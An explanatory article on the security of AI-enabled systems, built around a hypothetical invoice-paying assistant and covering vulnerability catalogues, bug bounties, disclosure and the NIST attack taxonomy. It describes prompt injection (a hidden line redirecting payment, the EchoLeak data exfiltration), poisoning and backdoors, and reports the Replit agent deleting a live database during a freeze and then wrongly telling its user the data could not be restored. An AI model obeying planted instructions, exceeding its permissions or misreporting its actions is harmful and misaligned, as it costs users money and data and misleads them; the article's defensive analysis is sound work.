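# Security of AI-enabled systems: finding and mitigating vulnerabilities, and how this differs from reliability

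## What do security and reliability mean for an AI-enabled system?

An AI-enabled system is a computer system in which one or more learned models affect what the whole system does. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Reliability is how consistently the system does its job under the conditions its owners expect. Security is how well it holds up against someone who is trying to make it fail or to get information out of it. Reliability and security problems have different sources, so people need to look for them in different ways, but the two are often confused because a wrong payment or a wrong diagnosis looks much the same whatever caused it.

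Official definitions of an AI-enabled system vary in breadth. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test military AI under realistic operating conditions, uses a very broad definition that covers "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on AI. That wording includes a stock database with one forecasting add-on. It also includes a program made entirely of hand-written rules, provided the program makes recommendations towards goals that people have set.

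Testers have good reason to treat rule-based programs separately from learned models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes rule-based AI as "just software", to which standard software tests apply. A learned model is harder to examine because it may have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which have no plain meaning in terms of the task.

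*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It counts a system as AI-enabled only if learned models materially influence behaviour that affects operational outcomes, meaning the results the system exists to produce. A system whose model runs offline and feeds a chart nobody acts on does not qualify. This definition is more useful for security work because it identifies where changing a model's output would change what happens in the world. However, "materially" is open to interpretation. A summary that looks like a side feature may matter a good deal if a manager reads it before signing.

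### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company installs an assistant to handle the invoices its suppliers email. The assistant opens each invoice, picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, and looks up the matching purchase order, which is the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. If the invoice and the purchase order agree, the assistant schedules a payment. The system's central component is a large language model, a learned model that takes in text and produces text. The system also includes a mail account, a program that turns scanned images into text, the purchasing database and a connection to the bank.

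A supplier sends a poor scan of an invoice. The total is €8,100, but the first digit is blurred and the assistant reads €3,100. The purchase order allows for delivery in instalments, so the smaller figure passes the check and the supplier is underpaid by €5,000. This is a reliability failure because nobody intended it, and poor scans are part of the ordinary work the company bought the assistant to handle.

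The next day an invoice arrives. A thief has added a line in pale grey type at the foot of the page, telling any automated reader that the supplier has changed banks, that the order check is already complete, and that payment should go to a new account today. The assistant schedules the payment, and the money goes to the thief. This is a security failure. The scan was clear and the software transcribed it correctly, so a better scanner would not have prevented the theft.

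The second case is an example of prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. (A prompt is the text someone gives a language model to steer it.) Allahbakhsh and colleagues explain that the attack works because the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the output of other tools can all reach the model in one stream of natural language. The company's payment rules and the thief's grey line are both sentences in that stream. Developers have tried to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not think this is impossible, but they judge the separation fragile in current systems and hard to validate when a task runs over several steps.

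Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the attacker plants the text in a document, web page or email for the model to read later. The invoice is an example, since the thief never logged in to anything and needed only the company's address where it receives bills.

This assistant would fit the military manual's definition of an AI-enabled system, but the manual's test procedures would not apply to it. The Department of Defense leaves generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) out of the manual until methods for testing it mature.

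### Why the whole system is the unit

Testing the language model alone would not settle either case. Whether a misread digit costs anyone money depends on the purchase-order check. Whether a planted sentence does depends on what the assistant may do without asking a person, and the company set those permissions when it connected the model to the bank. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that the same model error can be irrelevant in one deployment and critical in another. The flaw behind a failure may lie in the model, but it may equally lie in the prompt, the tools the developers let the model use, or how they divided authority between the system and its human operators.

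Attackers can also reach the AI component through the software around it. An attacker who guesses an accounts clerk's password, for example, doesn't need to fool the model with a crafted invoice. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) treats the AI portion as one component of a larger system, with risks ranging from data pipelines to the hardware and software supply chain. Sundar (2025), writing for a research centre at the US non-profit MITRE, likewise warns that AI-enabled systems are open to traditional attacks as well as new ones. The National Academies' advice on testing AI for the US Air Force puts this traditional kind of risk first, describing an adversary who exploits a vulnerability somewhere in the system to read, manipulate or shut off the AI component.

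A system can also fail when every part works. The Software Engineering Institute (2026), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches a safety analysis method based on the premise that complex systems fail through design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as broken components. In the invoice fraud, the scanning program transcribed what was on the page, and the bank connection carried out a properly formed order. The harm came from letting the program's output pass to the bank connection.

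The Department of Defense manual reflects the same priority. It allows testers to examine a model as a standalone component, which helps them evaluate how it learned, but requires them to examine it together with the other components, the people who work with it, and the system as a whole.

### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists usually try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can access it. A rival who extracts a supplier's prices from the invoice assistant breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can alter data, or the system's behaviour, without authority. The grey line is a breach of integrity. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. Someone attacks availability by flooding the mailbox with thousand-page attachments so that no bills go out at the end of the month.

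Attacks on learned models fit the same scheme. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues, list extraction (copying a model by querying it many times) and inference (working out facts about the training data) as threats to confidentiality. Evasion (crafting an input to get a wrong output) and poisoning (tampering with the training data) threaten integrity. Attacks that exhaust the system's computing resources threaten availability. Under this classification, AI security covers more than accuracy, since a model can give accurate answers while leaking information about its training data.

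An **adversary** is a person or program that chooses its actions to make the system fail in a way that serves its own ends. Unlike an accidental fault, such as a smudge on a page, an adversary can aim for the most damage and adapt when an attack stops working. For example, a fraudster who learns that grey type no longer works will try something else.

A **threat model** states an adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for the assistant might describe an outsider who wants a payment sent to his own account, can send as many emails as he likes, has no access to the company's network and has never seen the assistant's instructions. Calling the assistant secure means little without such a description, because it could withstand that outsider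 and still be vulnerable to an employee who can edit purchase orders.

A **weakness** is a type of flaw that can, under some conditions, lead to a vulnerability. One weakness, found in many products, is feeding a model text from outsiders in the same stream as the operator's instructions.

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in a particular system that an adversary could use to violate a security requirement. Suppose the company requires that money go only to accounts its staff have approved. The assistant has a vulnerability because it will pay an account that appears only in an invoice. If the same model only sorted invoices into folders, it would still have the weakness, but an adversary could not use it to violate this requirement. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) quotes the official definition for registering vulnerabilities, which ties these terms to harm to confidentiality, integrity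 or availability.

An **exploit** is the input or series of steps that uses a vulnerability. In the example, it is the grey line of type.

A **mitigation** is a change that removes a vulnerability, makes it harder to use or limits the harm. The company could have a clerk call the supplier, on a number already on file, before the assistant pays any new account. The grey line might still influence the model's output, but it could no longer cause a payment on its own. The risk that remains after mitigation is the **residual risk**, and someone at the company has to accept it. Here it would include the chance that a hurried clerk skips the call.

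### The vocabulary of reliability

**Reliability** is the degree to which a system performs as required, without failure, over a stated period and under stated conditions. If the company measures the assistant on typed invoices from twenty regular suppliers, it learns little about how reliably the assistant handles handwritten ones from new suppliers. It also learns little about how the assistant would perform against the thief, unless the stated conditions include his attacks.

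The Department of Defense uses "reliable" in a wider sense, as the name of one of its ethical principles for AI. Under this principle, a reliable capability has explicit and well-defined uses, gives consistent and accurate outputs, and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. This definition of reliability includes security, and standards bodies differ over how to divide the two.

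**Functional testing** checks that given inputs produce the behaviour the specification calls for. For example, a tester might submit an invoice for more than the purchase order allows and confirm that the assistant holds it back. The manual classes security tests as non-functional, along with performance and usability tests, because they concern qualities that a list of required behaviours does not capture. Security failures can still involve a system's intended functions. The assistant is meant to schedule payments, and the fraud consisted of getting it to do so for the wrong person.

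**Robustness** is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or by an adversary's choice. The term therefore covers both reliability and security. The Department of Defense manual applies it in one place to adversarial inputs and in another to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". A coffee stain and a forged line of type both test the assistant's robustness, but an assistant that copes with every stain may still be fooled by the first forgery. When a system is described as robust, it is useful to ask what changed in the tests and who chose the change.

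### Security as finding and reducing vulnerabilities

Much of the practical work on AI security assumes that security means finding vulnerabilities and then reducing them. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate security, which it describes as "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace", meaning computer networks in which an opponent is active. It lists safety separately, as minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm.

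The Software Engineering Institute, which has worked on software vulnerabilities for nearly four decades, describes its AI work in much the same way. Its podcast about its AI security incident response team, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), describes the need for a group that identifies and researches AI vulnerabilities and finds ways to mitigate them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* adds that the team also responds to threats and incidents. More recently, the institute helped build a public platform for reporting flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the platform is needed because a flaw in one model can recur across dozens of products that other companies have built on it, so a report has to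 reach everyone who can act on it.

But the institute has not always separated security from reliability. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) put both under one heading, "Robust and Secure AI", where the aim is to "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat". That aim is general enough to cover both the blurred total, which is a case of uncertainty, and the planted instruction, which is a threat.

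The vulnerability framing is useful because it gives people something to do. A vulnerability has a location and an owner, and someone can check whether a repair worked. But the framing describes an activity, while the manual's glossary defines security as a property, namely resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system, together with the protection of its data from people who have no right to it. Finding and repairing vulnerabilities is evidence of security but does not guarantee it, because the company could repair ten flaws in its assistant and leave in place the one that the thief will use.

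The framing also assumes that people can agree on what to count. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management systems. The invoice assistant shows why this is hard. One engineer could reasonably log the flaw against the language model, because it followed a stranger's sentence, and another against the company's own software, because it let that sentence trigger a transfer of money.

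## When is a fault in an AI-enabled system a security vulnerability?

Two public catalogues could help the engineers who disagree about where to log the invoice flaw. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product a number, so that people can tell they are discussing the same one. The CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration), which MITRE maintains, names types of weakness found in many products. Both catalogues were developed for ordinary software, and the people who run them are still working out how to cover AI.

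### What the CVE Program counts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters for AI because few companies have written down everything their assistant must never do. For example, if a stranger can get a company's assistant to pay them, the company has a vulnerability even if it never thought to forbid such payments.

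Organisations called numbering authorities apply the definition when they assign CVE numbers. Many are suppliers, and a supplier usually gets the first chance to number flaws in its own products. An authority may not grant or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI, and it should not treat a condition with no security impact as a vulnerability. It also should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the invoice company built its assistant only for its own use, the flaw the thief exploited would be a vulnerability without a CVE number.

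Under another rule, authorities should not normally count a detector bypass as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the product claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Many prompt injections look like detector bypasses, because the attacker rewords an instruction until a filter misses it. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, reports an early view from the CVE Program's AI working group. The group would generally exclude injections that amount to a detector bypass, but an injection that exposes personal data, for example, could receive a CVE number.

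That account is second-hand, and the official position was still a draft when the CVE Board (2025) discussed it in October. The working group's playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers covered prompt injection and bugs in how programs load saved models. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models.

Meanwhile, authorities have been deciding individual cases. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue out of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Few people would dispute that this is a vulnerability. A record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes how a logged-in user could get the chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS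 to reveal its hidden instructions. That is a breach of confidentiality only if someone was entitled to expect the instructions to stay secret. The authority decided that it was a breach and rated the loss as low.

### The CWE entries for AI

A CWE entry describes a weakness that could lead to a vulnerability, so an entry can exist without a victim or a particular product. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, a view of the list from April 2026, gathers seventeen weaknesses that matter for AI products. Four are specific to AI, and the other thirteen are also found in other software, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something.

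| Entry | The weakness | How it might appear in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | An automated recogniser does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it see the wrong thing | A supplier alters a scan so that the text reader takes a 3 for an 8 |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | The software forwards the model's payment order without comparing the account with the approved list |
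| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's directives | The model follows the thief's grey line |
| CWE-1434 | The settings that govern how a generative model produces output cause too many erroneous or unexpected outputs | An engineer allows so much randomness that the model miscopies account numbers |

CWE-1434 is the exception because its definition depends on an error rate and includes no adversary, so it reads like a reliability requirement. Its place on a security list is defensible, since a weakness only has to be capable of leading to a vulnerability and frequent miscopying might help a thief, but the same could be true of almost any source of error. Oddly, MITRE allows CWE-1434 to be used to label real vulnerabilities but discourages that use of CWE-1426, which covers unchecked output and has a much clearer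 link to security.

MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath them. For example, "prompt injection" describes what the attacker does, whereas CWE-1427 describes how the developer put the prompt together. According to the entry's guidance, as CIRCL reproduces it, the root cause may be a different weakness when the text came from a third party that the system should not have trusted, as with the invoice. One CVE record, for the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix, lists CWE-1427 alongside an older entry about accepting untrusted data together with trusted data.

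Both engineers can be right, because the system has two weaknesses. The model fails to separate the thief's text from its instructions, and the assistant can pay an unapproved account. The second weakness fits CWE-250, an older entry on running with more privileges than necessary, for which MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. The CVE Program would probably still treat the two as a single vulnerability, because its rules combine conditions that cause harm only when they occur together.

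### A test based on what the system is for

The catalogues start from products and their flaws. Allahbakhsh and colleagues start from what the system is supposed to achieve. They want to know when a tester can claim to have penetrated an AI-enabled system, given that an attacker may never break into a server or steal a password. They count a model's failure as penetration only if it meets four conditions:

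- There is a feasible path by which an adversary could cause it.
- The tester has stated a threat model.
- The system does something observable, and a learned model materially shapes that behaviour.
- The behaviour violates an operational objective, meaning an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve even under attack.

The grey line on the invoice meets all four conditions. The thief can email an invoice, the threat model describes an outsider with no access to the network, the assistant schedules a payment, and the payment breaks the rule about approved accounts. The blurred total also breaks a rule, since the company meant to pay what it owed, but no adversary caused the fault. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this a "non-security model failure" and suggest that the people responsible for model quality may be the ones who should handle it.

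Whether an attack is feasible depends on the threat model. Testing an attack that rewrites the model's parameters makes sense if the adversary has broken into the place where the company stores the model, but the result doesn't show what an outsider who can only send email could do. If the grey line changes the assistant's summary of the invoice but never the payment, the tester has found "behavioral susceptibility", which falls short of a vulnerability but may still justify monitoring the model or reducing its authority.

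"Operational objective" is broad enough to take in ordinary quality failures. The paper's examples include "correct diagnosis" and "trustworthy recommendation", and nearly any bad output falls short of one or the other. It is therefore mainly the requirement for an adversary that keeps quality failures from counting as vulnerabilities, and this requirement works well enough for honest mistakes.

It works less well when people provoke mistakes on purpose. Suppose a supplier notices that the assistant reads a smudged 3 as an 8, and begins smudging his invoices. The fault in the text reader is the same one that used to be a quality problem, but it now meets all four conditions. This seems right, because ordinary software bugs also become vulnerabilities when somebody can exploit them. A more awkward case is a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing something rude, without showing it to anyone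 or harming anyone. If the operator's objective is "trustworthy output", that also counts as penetration.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues guard against this by asking testers to define specific objectives before they begin. They reject "the assistant should be trustworthy" as a test objective and offer examples such as never downgrading a serious security incident without an analyst's confirmation. That helps, but the breadth of the test then depends on how carefully someone wrote the objectives. The CVE definition's reference to an "implicit" policy leaves similar latitude.

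The wording may also be too narrow. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say their definition still covers conventional break-ins, but read literally, it requires behaviour that a learned model has shaped. A burglar who copies the purchasing database breaches confidentiality without involving any such behaviour.

### Five cases

**A wrong answer to an honest question.** A clerk asks the invoice assistant when a bill is due and gets the wrong date. The company may lose a discount, but there is no adversary and no security impact, so the error isn't a vulnerability under either the CVE rules or the four-condition test. An attacker can still exploit a predictable error, even when the user's question is honest. Suppose a coding assistant regularly recommends the same nonexistent software library. An attacker could publish malicious code under that library's name and wait for programmers to install it.

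In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's emails and files. The attacker sent an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which helped the email get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the worker later asked Copilot a related question, its search could pull in the email along with internal documents. The instructions led the model to put private data into the web address of an image. The worker's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data out without the worker clicking anything.

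EchoLeak satisfies every definition discussed so far. Microsoft assigned it the number CVE-2025-32711, fixed it on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. Another company might not have assigned a number. OpenAI, for example, can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products but generally does not reserve them for flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025).

Companies often run a model on a server that takes requests from other programs. If the server accepts requests from anyone on the internet without a password, strangers can use up its computing time, and perhaps read or replace the models on it. The weakness is missing authorisation, which is unrelated to machine learning.

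Under the CVE Program rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability in the product, while a well-documented change made by an authorised user should not. Suppliers can still dispute whether an insecure default is a vulnerability. Ray, a framework for running AI workloads across many machines, accepted jobs without authentication. Its developer, Anyscale, contested CVE-2023-48022 on the grounds that its documentation told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network. Whether or not the fault lies in Ray, a company that exposes such a server has a vulnerability in its own system.

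In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. (An agent is a system that uses a model to choose and carry out actions.) Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then produced a message saying that he could not restore the data, which was wrong. Although the deletion looked like sabotage, there was no attacker, so under the four-condition test it was a model failure and not penetration.

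An agent that can delete a live database during a freeze has more privilege than it needs, which is the weakness in CWE-250. If an outsider could also get text in front of the agent, perhaps through a web page it reads while working, they might be able to cause the same deletion deliberately. The accident shows that the agent could delete the database, but to call the flaw a vulnerability, someone would have to find a way for an adversary to make it do so. Replit's response, which included separating development databases from live ones, made sense whether or not such a way exists.

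**The Amazon Q extension.** Also in July 2025, an outsider added code to the public source repository for one of the extensions for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon then shipped the altered version to customers. The code was meant to make the assistant wipe the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said a syntax error had stopped it from working.

This was a security failure because an outsider used an over-permissive access token in Amazon's build process to place instructions on customers' machines. Authorities may treat a product that someone has maliciously modified as a vulnerability, and Amazon assigned this one the number CVE-2025-8217. The incident is hard to fit into the four-condition test, however. The path was feasible and the outsider's aim was clear, but the assistant never carried out the instructions, so there was no harmful behaviour for a tester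 to observe. A conventional penetration tester would have counted the attack as successful once the altered code shipped.

### Where companies put jailbreaks and harmful content

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The rules of these programmes show which faults a company treats as security problems and will pay to hear about. The hard case is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

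OpenAI limits its CVE policy to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and bypasses of its usage policies, and directs people who find them to separate channels. OpenAI still calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which suggests that the vocabulary is unsettled. When it opened its bug bounty in 2023, it likewise excluded the content of model responses unless a report showed a further, verifiable effect on security.

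Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it launched a separate bounty for its AI products. It offered to pay for reports of attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions on a victim's account or leak a victim's data, and asked users to report jailbreaks and objectionable content through the products' feedback tools. Microsoft's Copilot bounty has excluded prompt injections that have no security effect on anyone except the person who typed them.

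All three companies look mainly at what an attack does to their own systems or to another user, and much less at the technique. A sentence that makes Copilot send out a colleague's email is a vulnerability, but a similar sentence that makes it write an insult, shown only to the person who asked, is a content problem. This rule is easy to apply and sends reports to people who can act on them, but it handles harm to outsiders poorly. If a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, the potential victims are neither users nor part of the company's systems. The four-condition test would count that jailbreak as penetration if the developer had made refusing such requests an operational objective.

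### Should people report flaws more broadly?

Some researchers think the security definition leaves too much out. Security teams have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a finder tells the supplier about a vulnerability and allows time for a repair before telling the public. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) see two obstacles to using this process for machine learning. A problem with a model has to be statistically valid, since one bad output may be chance, and many important complaints concern bias or trustworthiness, which the process was not built to handle. In a later version with Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, they proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which developers would publish fuller statements of what a model is meant to do and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour was a flaw.

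Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, define a flaw in general-purpose AI much as the CVE Program defines a vulnerability, except that the policy in question can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. They recommend a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect.

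In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues agree that existing channels are inadequate, but want a process specifically for AI security. They point out that general AI incident reports concentrate on who suffered harm. One proposed international format has 29 fields, none of which covers the attacker or what the attacker exploited. These schemes also do not provide for sharing details only with those who need them to build a defence, so a report could alert more attackers before a fix is ready.

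Outsiders can usually inspect vulnerable software, but companies often keep AI models and training data secret, which makes a reported flaw hard to verify. Bieringer and colleagues also note that the known attacks on AI generally don't depend on a particular model. If an attack may work on any model that accepts inputs, it is unclear who is responsible for addressing it. They propose an independent body to oversee reporting and guide the organisations affected.

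NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that a CVE number should identify a discrete weakness that someone can fix. If every model is open to manipulation by carefully chosen inputs, then giving each model its own CVE for that susceptibility only adds entries that defenders can't act on. The article compares a model to a database that runs a malicious query exactly as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track the specific altered file.

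The underlying worry is about triage, or deciding which reports need attention first. Every report takes time to assess, and the people who do this work already have too much to do. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described growing numbers of duplicate reports, false positives and hallucinated findings. Those reports mostly concerned software bugs flagged by AI tools, so they don't show what would happen if people began reporting biased answers. But a security team would understandably not want reports of bias and security flaws in one queue, because confirming a pattern of bias may take hundreds of trials and a different kind of expert, while a leaking mailbox may need a repair that afternoon.

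Keeping reports out of the system also makes triage harder. Keller argues that without shared identifiers, findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, and security teams struggle to spot duplicates or compare severity. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher who spoke at the July forum, said that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list does not necessarily mean the world is more dangerous.

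NVIDIA's objection is strongest against giving CVE numbers to general properties of models. It is weaker against Longpre and colleagues, who want shared reports and better routing but don't need every flaw to have a CVE number. It is also practical to accept reports before deciding whether they concern security, because the person reporting a fault often can't tell whether an adversary could use it. A customer whose agent has deleted a database knows only that the data is gone. Someone with access to the agent's permissions and inputs has to work out whether an outsider could make it happen again, and that person may never see the complaint if the company has filed it under poor model quality.

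## Which parts of the system does a security assessment cover?

To judge whether an outsider could cause a failure, an assessor needs to know the system's attack surface, which is every point where an outsider could influence the system or take something from it. In the invoice assistant, these points range from the model's training examples to the clerk who approves its payments.

| Layer | What an adversary could do | Property at risk |
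|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant forged invoices among the examples, or work out which real ones were there | Integrity; confidentiality |
| Model weights | Alter, copy or delete the file that stores them | Integrity; confidentiality; availability |
| Prompts and retrieved content | Hide an instruction in an invoice, or coax the assistant into revealing its own instructions | Integrity; confidentiality |
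| Tools and permissions | Get the assistant to make a payment or forward private emails | Integrity; confidentiality |
| Ordinary software | Use a flaw in the login page or the purchasing database | Any of the three |
| Hosting | Break into the server, or send it more work than it can handle | Any of the three |
| Suppliers | Tamper with a model or code library before the company installs it | Integrity first, then possibly the others |
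| Human operators | Persuade a clerk to approve a payment or share a password | Integrity; confidentiality |

Developers of large models collect much of their training data from the web, where no single organisation controls it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this when a published dataset is only a list of web addresses, by buying some of the listed domains and replacing their content. A company that trains a model further on its own records faces a smaller version of the same problem, because every supplier who sends it an invoice contributes a training example.

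A model's weights (its trained parameters) are valuable in themselves and can also contain sensitive information. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing AI-enabled systems, that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive data, its owners must assume the data is now part of the model and protect the model accordingly. For example, if the company trains its model on suppliers' bank details, a developer shouldn't copy that model to an unprotected laptop.

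Tampering with weights can be hard to notice. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, so it can run on cheaper machines. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once it is compressed. An assessor therefore needs to examine the version the company will run.

A security assessment also covers the operator's instructions to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report a test in which a small fixed set of questions, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts from some models. The documents that the system searches also need checking, because a single crafted document can steer the model's answers.

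If the assistant can send email, an attacker could instruct it to send the same malicious prompt to everyone in the address book, spreading it like a computer worm. Software limits on what an agent may do are supposed to contain this, but they have flaws. A list of incidents and findings from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, includes a June 2026 report that attackers could get around the command-line restrictions in ten of eleven AI coding agents.

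Ordinary software flaws can also give an attacker control of an agent. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its interface took a connection address from a web link without checking it, so opening a malicious link would send the victim's access token to the attacker, who could then change the agent's settings or act through its tools.

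Hosting providers often serve many customers from the same machines, so assessors need to check what separates one customer from another. In Dify, a platform for building AI applications, a signed-in user could craft a request that reached internal services outside their own workspace. Physical access to a device makes other attacks possible. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks, a common type of learned model, by measuring the electromagnetic signals a device gave off while running them.

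Suppliers are difficult to assess. Most organisations can't afford to train a large language model, so they get one from somebody else, and Kressel and colleagues say that these buyers have little or no means of determining the risks of running it. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, could plant hidden behaviour that survives the buyer's further training. Google Cloud reports that attackers, including a group called TeamPCP, have begun to direct supply-chain attacks at AI.

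Attackers can target a system's users through the model. In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions that led a chatbot to persuade its user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then leaked to the attacker. Employees may also be adversaries, and they can attack the system without touching the model.

### The attack classes in the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) classifies attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes inaccuracy that no adversary caused and leaves break-ins to the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues consider the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

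The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses the three familiar goals of availability, integrity and confidentiality, though it calls the last "privacy" instead of using security specialists' usual term. For generative AI, it adds a fourth, misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model. This includes jailbreaks, which many bug bounties exclude.

In an **evasion** attack, the adversary changes an input, often in a way a person would hardly notice, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. For example, researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier misread them. A white-box attacker can calculate which change will work, while a black-box attacker has to search for one by querying the model, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods.

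Real evasion can be much cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits.

**Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on junk messages padded with words from legitimate emails, which caused it to block legitimate mail. The attacker may instead want to change the results only for a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as the sunglasses or earrings that researchers have used in attacks on face recognition systems.

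Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve systems that kept learning after release. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the VirusTotal scanning service until it misclassified that family of malware. If the invoice assistant learns from every invoice it processes, the thief has a similar opportunity.

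**Model extraction** means using a model's answers to learn how it works or to build a substitute. A competitor might send thousands of invoices to an online invoice reader, record the results and train its own reader on them. Queries can't produce an exact copy, and even finding a functionally equivalent model generally takes too much computation to be practical. But Carlini and colleagues recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models using only queries. Information like this can bring an attacker closer to the white-box position, which makes evasion easier.

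An attacker may instead want to learn about the training data. In **membership inference**, the attacker tries to find out whether that data included a particular record. The answer can be sensitive even if the record's contents stay hidden, because knowing that somebody took part in a study of a rare disease may reveal their diagnosis.

One widely used method relies on the model's loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. Training pushes the loss down on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen a record before. For a record x with correct answer y, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data if

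ℓ(f(x), y) < τ

where f(x) is the model's output, ℓ is the loss and τ is a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. Some versions of the attack work even when the model returns only its final answer, without a confidence score.

Other attacks reveal more than whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference estimates facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of a competitor's invoices that come from one country. An attacker who gives a language model the beginning of a passage from its training data can sometimes get it to continue with a person's phone number or email address.

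**Resource exhaustion** attacks availability by making the model do far more computation than usual. The taxonomy calls the version for predictive models an energy-latency attack, which requires only the ability to send inputs. With a language model, the input can be a short instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an invoice telling the assistant to repeat a long task before answering, which would delay the day's other invoices. Researchers have also made a model return nothing by instructing it to begin each sentence with the end-of-text marker.

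Prompt injection spans these classes because an attacker can use it for any of the four goals. The same thief could email one invoice to redirect a payment, another to extract a supplier's prices and a third to stall the system. An assessor who tests only for redirected payments would miss the other two attacks.

### What functional tests miss

Suppose the company tests the assistant on 1,000 old invoices, and it reads 990 correctly. If a burglar then copies the model's weights, the assistant will still read 990 correctly, because copying a file doesn't change the original. The test results stay the same even though the company has lost something valuable, perhaps including its suppliers' details.

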